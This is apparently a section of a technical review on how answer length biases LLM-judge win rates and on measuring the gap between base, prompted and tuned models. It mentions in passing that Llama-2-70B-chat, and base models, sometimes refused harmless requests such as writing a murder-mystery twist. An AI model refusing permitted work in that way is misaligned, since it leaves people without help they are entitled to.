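AdapAlpaca can judge two models against different baseline answers, which makes their win rates harder to compare. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, DPO raised the win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. It also raised the average answer length from 184 words to 267, which moves the average into the next length range. Part of the 7.0-point gain may therefore come from the change in baseline answers.

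An evaluator can also match the two models' answers by length, having the judge compare them only on instructions where the lengths differ by less than, say, 20%. But these instructions may be unrepresentative. If a tuned model is brief only when a question has a one-line answer, the matched pairs will mostly come from easy questions, and the result won't apply to the other instructions.

### Swapping which answer is longer

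Matching is impossible when the better answer is nearly always the longer one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *JudgmentBench*. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, and practicing lawyers compared the answers in pairs. The lawyers preferred the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have selected that answer 99.3% of the time, so no regression on these pairs could separate quality from length.

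The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the same model rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by the same margin. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400 words. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs made 300 new comparisons. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

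A simple model splits these figures into a part due to quality, Q, and a part due to length, L, both in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

Length helps the excellent answer before the reversal and hurts it by the same amount afterward. The two win rates' differences from 50% therefore give Q + L = 20.3 and Q − L = −6.3, where Q is the effect of quality and L is the effect of length. Adding the equations gives Q = (20.3 − 6.3)/2 = 7.0 points, and subtracting them gives L = (20.3 + 6.3)/2 = 13.3 points. At equal length, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time, keeping about a third of its original advantage. The same calculation in log odds gives nearly the same share.

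The uncertainty is large, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 13.2 points for quality and 5.7 to 20.5 points for length. The share that remains could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. These intervals allow for differences between lawyers but not for several comparisons coming from the same task.

Yang and colleagues caution that the 13.3 points are not necessarily bias. The longer version may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting may change its quality in other ways. If the new versions were better than the old ones, the calculation attributes some of that improvement to length and understates the remaining advantage. If stretching the answers made them worse, the calculation overstates the remaining advantage. Someone could check the new versions for added or lost content to see which error is more likely.

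The size of the length difference seemed to matter little in the original comparisons. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length differences and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded mainly to which answer was longer, rather than to how much longer it was. If language-model judges do the same, even the flattening curve in AlpacaEval's regression rises too slowly when the length difference is near zero.

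Rewriting a base model's answers this way is harder, because the model often can't follow a request for a certain number of words. If another model rewrites them, its ability affects the result. The tuned model can usually shorten its answers instead, but the formula for reversing the lengths gives a negative target when the tuned model's answer is more than twice as long as the base model's. If the tuned model's answer is 300 words and the base model's is 100, the target is 2 × 100 − 300, or −100 words.

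A simpler method is to have the tuned model rewrite its answer to the length of the base model's answer. The judge then compares the two at equal length, so the result does not depend on assuming that length helps and hurts by the same amount. This method measures the tuned model's advantage only at the shorter length, and any information lost in shortening counts against the tuned model.

### Style control

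Chatbot Arena has no fixed baseline, since voters see many different pairs of models. It ranks them with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts a win from the difference between two strengths. Style control, which LMSYS introduced in August 2024, adds terms for length and markdown:

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Here β is a model's strength. The four z values are normalized differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each γ measures how strongly voters respond to one of these features. The ranking uses only the β values, so it compares the models as if their answers had the same style.

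LMSYS fitted the model three times with different controls:

| Controls | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing puts each feature in units of its standard deviation, one standard deviation of extra length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. One standard deviation of extra lists raises it to 51%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. When a study controls only for formatting, an apparent effect of lists can therefore be an effect of length.

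Markdown still affected the ranking more than its small coefficients suggest. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 14th, while controlling for markdown alone moved it to 8th. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 8th with length control and to 11th with markdown control. Someone comparing a tuned model whose answers are heavily formatted with a model whose answers are plain should control for both length and markdown.

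The main difference from the LC win rate is that all models share the same γ values, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model. Sharing helps with a weak model that wins too rarely to provide a good estimate of its own. It also helps when a model's answers are all about the same length, because the length effect can be estimated from votes on other models. But it assumes that voters respond to length in the same way whichever models they compare. That could be wrong if one model's extra length is mostly useful detail and another's is padding.

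Sharing brings no benefit when there are only two models, because the regression has no other votes to use. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of content.

The method is still in use. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its Search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. This implies that style control was the default on its other leaderboards. In May 2026, Arena added terms to several leaderboards for two other biases it had found in a new kind of vote. One favored the answer on the left, and the other favored models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI also controls for how long an answer takes to load. Arena-Hard uses the same kind of regression on an automatic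 judge's verdicts.

### Correcting scores by local regression

A reward model scores each answer separately, so its length bias can appear as higher scores for longer answers. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate this bias from a large set of scored answers and subtract it from the scores, without retraining the model.

They assume that a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length. They also assume that true quality is unrelated to length on average. The average score at each length then shows the bias. If r is an answer's score and r̂(ℓ) is the average score near length ℓ, the corrected difference between two answers is

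(r₁ − r₂) − [ r̂(ℓ₁) − r̂(ℓ₂) ]

Suppose a 300-word answer scores 2.4 and a 100-word answer scores 1.9, and answers of those lengths usually score 2.2 and 1.5. The longer answer leads by 0.5, but the usual lead at these lengths is 0.7, so the corrected difference is −0.2 and the shorter answer wins.

The researchers estimate the average with a method called LOWESS. For each length, it fits a straight line to a share of the data with the most similar lengths, giving the closest answers the most weight. It then fits the line again, giving less weight to answers with unusual scores. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

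The correction improved the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points, or 3.11 when combined with a fixed penalty for each character. Some of that gain may come from the test set, where always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. Favoring shorter answers therefore tends to raise accuracy there whether or not it removes a bias.

The AlpacaEval results are more relevant to win rates. Huang and colleagues converted GPT-4 Turbo's preferences to log odds, estimated how these varied with the difference in length, and subtracted that estimate. The table gives rank correlations with three versions of the Chatbot Arena ranking from 2024.

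| Chatbot Arena ranking | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.927 | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| August | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| August, controlled for length | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.965 |

Local regression does almost as well as the LC win rate without using information about which model wrote each answer. The table is also useful evidence about the LC win rate, because an outside group produced it and it includes the raw win rate. Length control improves the correlation in all three rows, but only slightly with the August votes that were not controlled for length.

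Local regression is risky for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because it has no term for which model wrote each answer. Suppose every base answer has 100 words and scores 1, and every tuned answer has 300 words and scores 3. Subtracting the average score at each length then leaves no difference between the models, even if the tuned answers are better for reasons unrelated to length.

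Fitting the averages to answers from many other models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if better models generally write longer answers. Huang and colleagues let the user subtract only part of the estimated bias, which helps if the user has some independent evidence of how much of the preference for length is justified.

### Telling the judge to ignore length

Telling a judge to ignore length is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. All the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested received such an instruction, yet they were biased for or against padding. Since none was tested without it, the results can't show whether the instruction reduced the bias, had no effect or made the newer judges score long answers too low.

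To measure the instruction's effect, the evaluator runs the same padded pairs with and without it and compares the two signed bias scores. The evaluator should also run the control pairs both ways. If the judge starts choosing the incomplete answers, the instruction has made it ignore useful content. Even when the instruction helps, the evaluator should report answer lengths and check the remaining bias.

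### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on how much the two models' lengths overlap and on whether new judgments are possible.

| Comparison | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many models against one baseline, with stored verdicts | LC regression | unreliable for very weak models and for those that are almost always longer or shorter |
| Many models against one another | Bradley–Terry with length and markdown terms | length may affect some models' results differently |
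| Two models whose answers often have similar lengths | direct comparison of matched answers | the matched instructions may be unusual |
| A tuned model that almost always writes more than its base model | tuned answers rewritten at the base model's length | shortening may remove useful content |
| Two models that can both write to a requested length | comparisons before and after reversing the lengths | rewriting may change quality |
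| Reward-model scores for answers from many models | local regression | it may remove real differences in quality that go with length |
| A published raw win rate with only average lengths | length normalization, as a rough check | the result depends on the chosen temperature |
| Stored verdicts with many longer and many shorter answers | length-balanced win rate, as a rough check | it ignores the size of the length differences |

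## Measuring the gap between a base model and its tuned version

To measure how much of a tuned model's advantage remains at equal length, an evaluator needs the raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates of both the base model and the tuned model. All four rates must come from the same judge, baseline and instructions. AlpacaEval's software still shows raw win rates next to LC ones, according to its README on PyPI, but few papers print both for a base model.

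### Stating the surviving gap

The surviving share is the gap after length control divided by the gap before it:

share = (LC_tuned − LC_base) / (raw_tuned − raw_base)

The four win rates can go in as percentages or as log odds. Two models from the leaderboard of Dubois and colleagues show how much the choice matters:

| | Raw | LC | Raw, log odds | LC, log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 30.2% | −1.67 | −0.84 |
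| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% | 5.9% | −3.62 | −2.77 |
| Gap | 13.2 points | 24.3 points | 1.95 | 1.93 |

Length control nearly doubles the gap in percentage points (a surviving share of 184%) but hardly changes it in log odds (a share of 99%). Both models write less than the baseline, and the correction raised each model's win rate by about 0.84 in log odds. That increase adds 14 points to a win rate of 16% but only 3 points to a win rate of 3%.

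This example shows only the arithmetic. GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B have different base models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

Log odds are usually the better scale when the base model scores near zero, but they also magnify noise there. Alpaca's 2.6% win rate has a standard error of up to 0.6 points, which is about 0.2 in log odds. Reporting both scales lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

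If the judge compares the base model directly with its tuned version, the tuned model is the baseline and scores 50% by definition. The share is then (50 − LC_base)/(50 − raw_base) if the gap is measured in percentage points. If the gap is measured in log odds, the share is the base model's LC log odds divided by its raw log odds, because a 50% win rate has log odds of zero.

### Base models against a lightly tuned opponent

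The most informative direct comparison comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), in which Hewitt, Liu and colleagues studied how little training makes a base model follow instructions. They compared each model with a version of its base model instruction-tuned on LIMA, the 1,030 examples collected by Zhou and colleagues. They report LC win rates on the AlpacaEval instructions, so 50% means a model is as good as its LIMA-tuned version at equal length.

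The experiments used two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. Developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, which would make it less surprising for a "base" model to follow instructions. OLMo's developers did not intentionally do this, but we have no such assurance for Llama 2.

In response tuning, the researchers trained each model on LIMA's answers with the instructions deleted, so the training data had examples of good answers but no link between an answer and its instruction. In single-task tuning, they trained models on a narrow kind of text, such as Python snippets or poems, then tested them on the general instructions.

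| Training | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% ± 0.14 | 4.7% ± 0.57 |
| LIMA answers only | 1,030 | 43.3% ± 1.1 | 43.7% ± 1.7 |
| Grade-school math | 1,000 | 23.7% ± 0.74 | 30.3% ± 0.6 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% ± 0.97 | 21.9% ± 0.48 |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% ± 0.70 | 10.4% ± 1.0 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% ± 0.81 | 21.5% ± 0.86 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% ± 0.36 | 6.3% ± 1.1 |

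The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs. They don't include the uncertainty from using only 805 instructions, which can add as much as 1.7 points when the win rate is near 50%.

Response tuning nearly closed the gap. Some LIMA answers begin by restating the question, so response tuning might still have taught the model the link between instruction and answer. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 find 99 such answers and rewrite them without the restatement. With the rewritten answers, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before, although it varied more between runs. Replacing the "user" and "assistant" tags in the prompt with the meaningless labels A and B lowered Llama's win rate only from 43.3% to 41.8%.

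A further test suggests why this works. It measured how often a model gives an instruction's own answer a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction. The Llama base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models could already match answers to instructions, but they gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer.

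Training alone is not enough to make a model follow instructions. The chess-tuned models answered almost every instruction with a chess game and did about as badly as the base models. Models given the other four kinds of narrow training wrote biographies or recipes when asked for them, usually with small traces of the training data. The math-tuned model, for example, often ended an ordinary answer with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did.

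### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without any training. At each step they multiplied the Llama base model's probability for every possible next token by a factor from three simple rules:

p(w) ∝ p_base(w) · e^r(w)

Here r(w) is the total score that the rules give to token w. The stopping rule adds 15/250 to the score of the end-of-answer token for every token already written. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which multiplies the odds of stopping by about 400. The repetition rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already used, which cuts its odds to about a fifth. The last rule changes the scores of 15 tokens throughout the answer. It makes "I" and "should" much less likely, because the base model often used such words to refuse harmless requests, and makes markdown symbols slightly more likely.

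| Llama-2-7B with | LC win rate against the LIMA-tuned model |
|---|---|
| no rules | 2.4% ± 0.14 |
| all three rules | 24.4% ± 0.40 |
| no stopping rule | 10.4% ± 0.30 |
| no repetition rule | 14.3% ± 0.58 |
| no fixed token changes | 16.3% ± 0.25 |

The three rules did about as well as the best narrow training. Removing the stopping rule caused the largest drop, 14 points, but that drop doesn't measure the effect of stopping alone. The repetition rule penalizes every word already used, so without a stopping rule, an answer gradually runs out of ordinary words. That probably makes long answers worse than the base model's own.

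How much of the base model's deficit these changes remove depends on the scale again:

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Deficit removed, percentage points | Deficit removed, log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers only | 86% | 93% |
| All three rules | 46% | 69% |
| Training on grade-school math | 45% | 68% |
| Rules without the stopping rule | 17% | 42% |

The opponent in these comparisons was tuned on only 1,030 examples, and a fully tuned assistant would probably be harder to beat. The results therefore show that small changes recover most of what a small amount of instruction tuning adds.

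### What this says about length

The untouched base model's deficit is almost certainly not an artifact of length. Its win rate of 2.4% is 3.7 log-odds units below 50%. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for detailed instead of concise answers, its raw score changed by 1.8 units. If Hewitt and colleagues used the same judge, even a length effect that large would explain only about half of the deficit.

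The rule-based answers also suggest that the judge was not simply rewarding length. They all ended before 250 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters, yet they won ten times as often as the base model's answers, which were probably longer.

The study still can't show what share of the gap length explained, because it reports neither raw win rates nor answer lengths. For Llama-2-7B, at least 95% of the raw gap in percentage points must remain after controlling for length, since the LC gap is 47.6 points and a losing model's raw gap can't exceed 50. But any model this weak would have a similarly high minimum. In log odds, the remaining share would be 70% if the raw win rate were 0.5%, and 169% if it were 10%.

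### When the base model never stops

Even with raw scores, the length correction can fail for a base model. It needs both longer and shorter answers from each model, but base models often don't stop on their own, so nearly all of their answers may run to the generation limit.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that every answer from a base model is 8,000 characters long. The baseline's answers range from 500 to 4,000 characters, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The scaled difference d/s then runs from 4 to 7.5, and its tanh from 0.9993 to 1. The length term is practically a constant, φc, with c close to 1. Leaving out the instruction term, the regression predicts the same probability for every instruction:

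q = logistic(θ + φc)

The verdicts determine the sum θ + φc and nothing else. Adding kc to θ and subtracting k from φ leaves every prediction unchanged, whatever the value of k. The LC win rate depends on θ alone. For a base model with a raw win rate of 5%, whose log odds are −2.94, all of these fits match the verdicts equally well:

| φ | θ | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3.94 | 1.9% |
| 0 | −2.94 | 5.0% |
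| −1 | −1.94 | 12.5% |

Something other than the data has to choose between them, and that is the regularization penalty. If the penalty is λ_θθ² + λ_φφ² and is weak enough for the fit to reproduce the raw log odds u, the smallest penalty comes at

θ = u · λ_φ / (λ_φ + c²λ_θ)

With equal penalties and c = 1, θ is half of u, and the LC win rate is 19%. With a much heavier penalty on φ, θ approaches u and the LC win rate stays at 5%. AlpacaEval's extra penalty on φ moves the LC win rate toward 5%. A reader who sees nearly equal raw and LC scores may conclude that length made no difference, even though the verdicts contain no information about the effect of length.

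In practice, a few answers usually do stop early, so φ is uncertain without being completely undetermined. Let t̄ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of tanh(d/s) over the instructions. For a simple logistic regression without a penalty, and with about the same chance p of winning everywhere, the standard error of θ is roughly

SE(θ) ≈ √[ (1 + t̄²/σ²) / (n · p · (1 − p)) ]

With 805 instructions and p = 5%, good overlap in lengths (t̄ = 0.2, σ = 0.7) gives a standard error of 0.17, so an LC estimate of 5% has a 95% interval from about 3.6% to 6.8%. With poor overlap (t̄ = 0.95, σ = 0.1), the standard error is 1.5, and the interval runs from 0.3% to 52%. Verdicts given as probabilities are somewhat less noisy than this formula assumes, but the second interval would still be too wide to be useful.

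Some of the problem would remain even with a narrow interval. If no answers are close to the baseline's length, the prediction at equal length depends on the assumed shape of the tanh curve in a region without data.

### A Llama base model with both scores

Chen and colleagues, whose Qwen results included the LC win rates of exactly 50, also tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after DPO in the same evaluation. In their tables, "Base" means the reference model without a trained adapter. This model appears to have had no assistant training, because they name it without the "Instruct" label that Meta gives its tuned versions, and its answers include empty and very long ones. The versions below were trained directly with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, so they are not fully tuned assistants either.

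| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Empty answers | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.81% ± 0.81 | 3.44% | 67 | 6,223 |
| DPO, middle layers | 7.59% ± 0.91 | 4.59% | 56 | 5,978 |
| DPO, all layers | 7.47% ± 0.90 | 4.99% | 53 | 5,955 |

The base model's answers average 6,223 characters, about three times the 2,049 of AlpacaEval's official baseline, so the identification problem probably applies to it. The averages don't show how many answers reached the length limit, and the limit itself is unclear. Chen and colleagues state a cap of 512 new tokens, but 6,223 characters of English is normally about 1,500 tokens. Either the AlpacaEval runs used a higher cap or one of the two figures is wrong.

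Length control lowers the base model's score from 5.81% to 3.44%. The judge may have rewarded the model's long answers, but the 67 empty answers could also produce much of this drop. Suppose that the judge doesn't care about length and that empty answers win 1% of the time. Suppose also that all the other answers are far longer than the baseline's, so that tanh is about +1 for them and about −1 for the empty ones. The nonempty answers must then win 6.2% of the time to give the raw score.

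A regression without penalties fits both groups exactly:

θ + φ = −2.71

θ − φ = −4.60

The solution is θ = −3.65, which gives an LC win rate of 2.5%. The correction more than halves the model's score even though the judge has no length bias, because it attributes the failure of empty answers to their shortness. A penalty on φ would move the result back toward 5.81%, so this mechanism can produce the published 3.44%.

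The effect of DPO is also too small to divide into shares. Training all layers raised the raw score by 1.66 points and the LC score by 1.55, so 93% of the gain remained after length control. Measured in log odds, the share is 144%. But if the two raw scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 1.2 points, so the raw gap might be zero. The true error is probably smaller because both scores come from the same instructions, but calculating it requires the individual verdicts.

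### What other comparisons leave out

Many papers omit one of the four numbers. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, studied the path between base and tuned models by mixing their weights:

W = W_base + λ(W_tuned − W_base)

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. Length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were measured for 18 open models as λ varied from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth, with GPT-4o as the judge.

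The advantage did not grow evenly with λ. Llama-2 70B was 16.6 points below its fully tuned version at λ = 0.25, but within 1% of that version's score at λ = 0.625. Llama-3 70B also came within 1% at λ = 0.625, and Llama-3.3 70B did so at λ = 0.75. For these larger models, the last quarter or more of the weight change added almost nothing when length was held equal.

İrsoy and colleagues suspected that tuning makes models too wordy, but they report no raw win rates, so we can't tell whether a raw score would have kept rising after the LC score leveled off. They also did not score base models that lacked a chat template, the format that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins, so the curves for those models include no score from before tuning.

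*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) has the opposite omission. It compares each preference-trained model directly with its untrained counterpart on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, but reports only raw win rates, which measure the total effect of training. Both models use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and a limit of 1,024 new tokens. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is instructed not to prefer an answer merely for being longer. The shared limit makes the comparison easier to repeat, but a model that doesn't stop will still fill all 1,024 tokens.

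The word "base" can also mislead. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) gives raw and length-controlled scores in columns headed "Llama3.1-8B-Base" and "Qwen2.5-7B-Base", but every score is for a tuned version of the named model. The lowest Llama-3.1-8B scores, 2.79% raw and 3.06% length-controlled, are for a version instruction-tuned on UltraChat-200k. A reader who took these for the untuned model's scores would mistake the gain from preference training for the gain from all tuning.

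### Running the comparison

1. Fix the prompt format, the decoding method, the generation limit and the stopping rule before generating any answers, and use them for both models. A common stopping rule for base models ends the answer when the model starts to write a new question. Such a rule supplies a skill that tuning would otherwise teach, so it is worth reporting results with and without it.

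2. Count how each answer ended: by itself, through the stopping rule, at the limit or with no text at all. Treat empty answers separately, so that they don't determine φ. If 8% of the answers are empty and never win, and the LC win rate on the rest is 6%, the combined figure is 0.92 × 6%, or 5.5%.

3. Report the overlap in lengths before fitting anything. The useful figures are the average lengths, the share of instructions on which the model wrote more than its opponent, and the ratio t̄/σ. At a ratio of 2, the standard error of θ is already more than twice what it would be with balanced lengths.

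4. If there is little overlap, don't fit the regression. One alternative is to cut the longer answer to the length of the shorter one, as *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) does for continuations of web text, with a maximum of 128 tokens. Its judge has instructions to ignore endings in mid-sentence. When the base model runs on, the tuned answer is the shorter one and stays whole. The cut also hides the base model's failure to stop, which a user would notice, so the uncut raw win rate belongs next to the result.

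5. If the lengths do overlap, have the judge compare the two models directly and fit the regression with several penalty strengths. An LC win rate that moves by several points when the penalty changes is mostly a product of the penalty. Use a bootstrap for the interval.

6. Publish the raw and LC win rates with the gap in both percentage points and log odds. Give a surviving share only if the raw gap is clearly different from zero.

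## Measuring the gap for prompted and lightly tuned models

Prompted or lightly tuned models come closer to the answer quality of fully tuned models than untouched base models do, so a judge's length bias can matter more when comparing them. Where researchers report answer lengths, length seems to explain little of the gap with fully tuned models. The size of the gap depends heavily on the examples in the prompt and on which tuned model is the opponent.

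### Three examples in the prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, proposed a prompt called URIAL. It contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, then three questions with carefully written answers. Two of the answers greet the user, give a detailed numbered list and end with a short closing remark. The third politely refuses a harmful request. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question.

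They tested it on 1,000 instructions, 42% of them from AlpacaEval. For 800 ordinary instructions, GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. For 200 harmful requests, ChatGPT scored the answers on safety.

| Model | Average score | Average without safety | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 2.90 | 3.16 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B with URIAL | 4.33 | 4.34 | 200 |
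| Llama-2-7B-chat (tuned) | 4.47 | 4.36 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B with URIAL | 4.63 | 4.58 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 4.44 | 4.38 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B with URIAL | 4.74 | 4.69 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat (tuned) | 4.67 | 4.60 | 258 |

The prompt closed 91% of the gap between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and nearly all of it when safety was excluded. With the prompt, the other two base models outscored their tuned versions. Lin and colleagues conclude that when the base model is strong, tuning "may not be as crucial for alignment as previously believed". They limit this conclusion to the kinds of tasks they tested and note that coding and mathematics may still need tuning.

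A preference for long answers can't explain the 70B result, because the prompted model's answers were a third shorter than the chat model's. It could have helped Mistral, whose prompted answers were 20% longer than the tuned model's. But with an eight-example version of the prompt, Mistral's answers dropped to 161 words and still scored 4.62, so length probably explains little of Mistral's lead either.

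In comparisons on 100 instructions, people rated 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the 70B pairs as ties. When they chose a winner, they picked the prompted model about twice as often as the tuned one.

The test may still have favored URIAL. URIAL's example answers have an engaging tone, and engagement was one of the scored qualities. Llama-2-70B-chat also sometimes refused harmless requests, such as one for a twist in a murder mystery, which made it a weaker comparison.

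Lin and colleagues also checked how the base model ranked each token that Llama-2-7B-chat chose in its answers. The base model ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the other tokens were stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank".

This is good evidence that the base model can continue a tuned model's answer, but weaker evidence that it would write the same answer alone, because at each step it saw everything the tuned model had already written. A few early tokens such as "Here are some" can turn a one-line answer into a long list.

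### What the examples contribute

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the URIAL prompt and tested Llama 2 models of three sizes on 200 of the same instructions. Every version with the prompt's examples beat every version without them, even when the model without them was ten times as large.

Two of the 7B results have nearly equal output lengths. With the instructions and formatting but no examples, the model's average output length was 171 and it scored 3.25. With the instructions and examples but no formatting, the length was 182 and the score was 4.34. The examples therefore seem to improve the answers in ways that a 6% increase in length can't explain.

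Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested which part of each example matters. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 out of 10 on the first turn of MT-Bench with the full URIAL prompt, and 6.94 with the example answers but not their questions. Similarly, tuning on answers alone nearly matched ordinary instruction tuning. The model scored 5.90 with questions but no answers, below its 6.52 with no examples, and 5.04 when each question was paired with another question's answer.

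With six examples, the questions mattered more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with complete pairs and 6.98 with answers alone.

### Stronger tuned opponents

The same study compared URIAL with the official tuned versions of nine base models on MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored each answer, with no correction for length.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
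|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

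On the first turn, URIAL beat the tuned model only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two base models that beat their tuned versions in the original study. The claim that prompting can match tuning therefore doesn't hold for the newer models here.

The second-turn gaps are larger, probably because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Adding a second turn to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, which closed almost half of the gap. AlpacaEval has only single-turn instructions, so it doesn't measure this benefit of tuning.

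The MT-Bench scores come without answer lengths, so they can't show how much of the tuned models' lead is due to length. In the July 2024 leaderboard reproduced by Klu, the tuned version of Llama-3-70B had a raw win rate of 33.2% and an LC win rate of 34.4%. This suggests that its standing against GPT-4 Turbo owed little to length, but the figures don't show whether the same is true of the prompted version.

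### Length-controlled scores for prompted models

Zhao and colleagues also report LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Besides URIAL, they tried random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers generated with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.92% | 2.99% |
| URIAL, three examples | 8.22% | 7.28% |
| SkillMix, three examples | 12.50% | 11.56% |
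| SkillMix, ten examples | 14.86% | 15.11% |
| SkillMix, fifty examples | 13.80% | 15.49% |

URIAL raised the two models' length-controlled win rates by 1.09 and 0.94 in log odds. Ten SkillMix examples raised them by about 1.75, and further examples added little. Since these scores already control for length, longer answers probably don't explain the improvement. The scores without examples are the least certain, because the correction can fail when a base model doesn't stop generating text.

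The study gives only the LC win rates of the prompted models, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap to the official tuned models was due to length. Someone who has a tuned model's LC score can calculate the gap at equal length, but the result depends on the prompt. If a tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored a hypothetical 20%, its lead would be 12.7 points (1.16 in log odds) over URIAL and 4.9 points (0.34) over the ten-example prompt.

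A comparison should therefore use the best prompt available, but a prompt chosen with one benchmark can lower the score on another. The researchers tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example after URIAL's three and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. For Llama-3.1-8B, both the MT-Bench score and the LC win rate improved. For Mistral, the MT-Bench score rose from 7.00 to 7.52, but the LC win rate fell from 8.22% to 7.53%. The search may have overfitted MT-Bench's 80 questions or found an example that made the answers longer.

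The newest base model in these tests is Llama 3.1, from 2024, so the gap may be different for more recent ones.

### The effect of decoding

Some of URIAL's success comes from its decoding method. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a penalty for repeated tokens. When Zhao and colleagues ran Mistral-7B-v0.2 with the same kind of decoding but no examples, it scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

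Random sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token. A base model continues from whatever it has just written, so one odd token can turn an answer into another kind of text. Greedy decoding avoids this but tends to produce loops, which the penalty helps to break. The tuned Mistral model scored about the same under all the settings tested. Part of the benefit of tuning is therefore that the model copes better with random sampling, which a comparison using only greedy decoding does not measure.

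The bare model's score of 6.61 may overstate its quality. MT-Bench scores each answer alone, so an adequate answer can get a decent score. AlpacaEval compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the same base model had an LC win rate of 2.9% on it without examples.

Both studies applied the repetition penalty to base models only. A comparison should therefore report the decoding settings for each model and include the base model without examples, decoded the same way as the prompted version. Otherwise, the prompt will get credit for an improvement that came from decoding.

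### A thousand training examples

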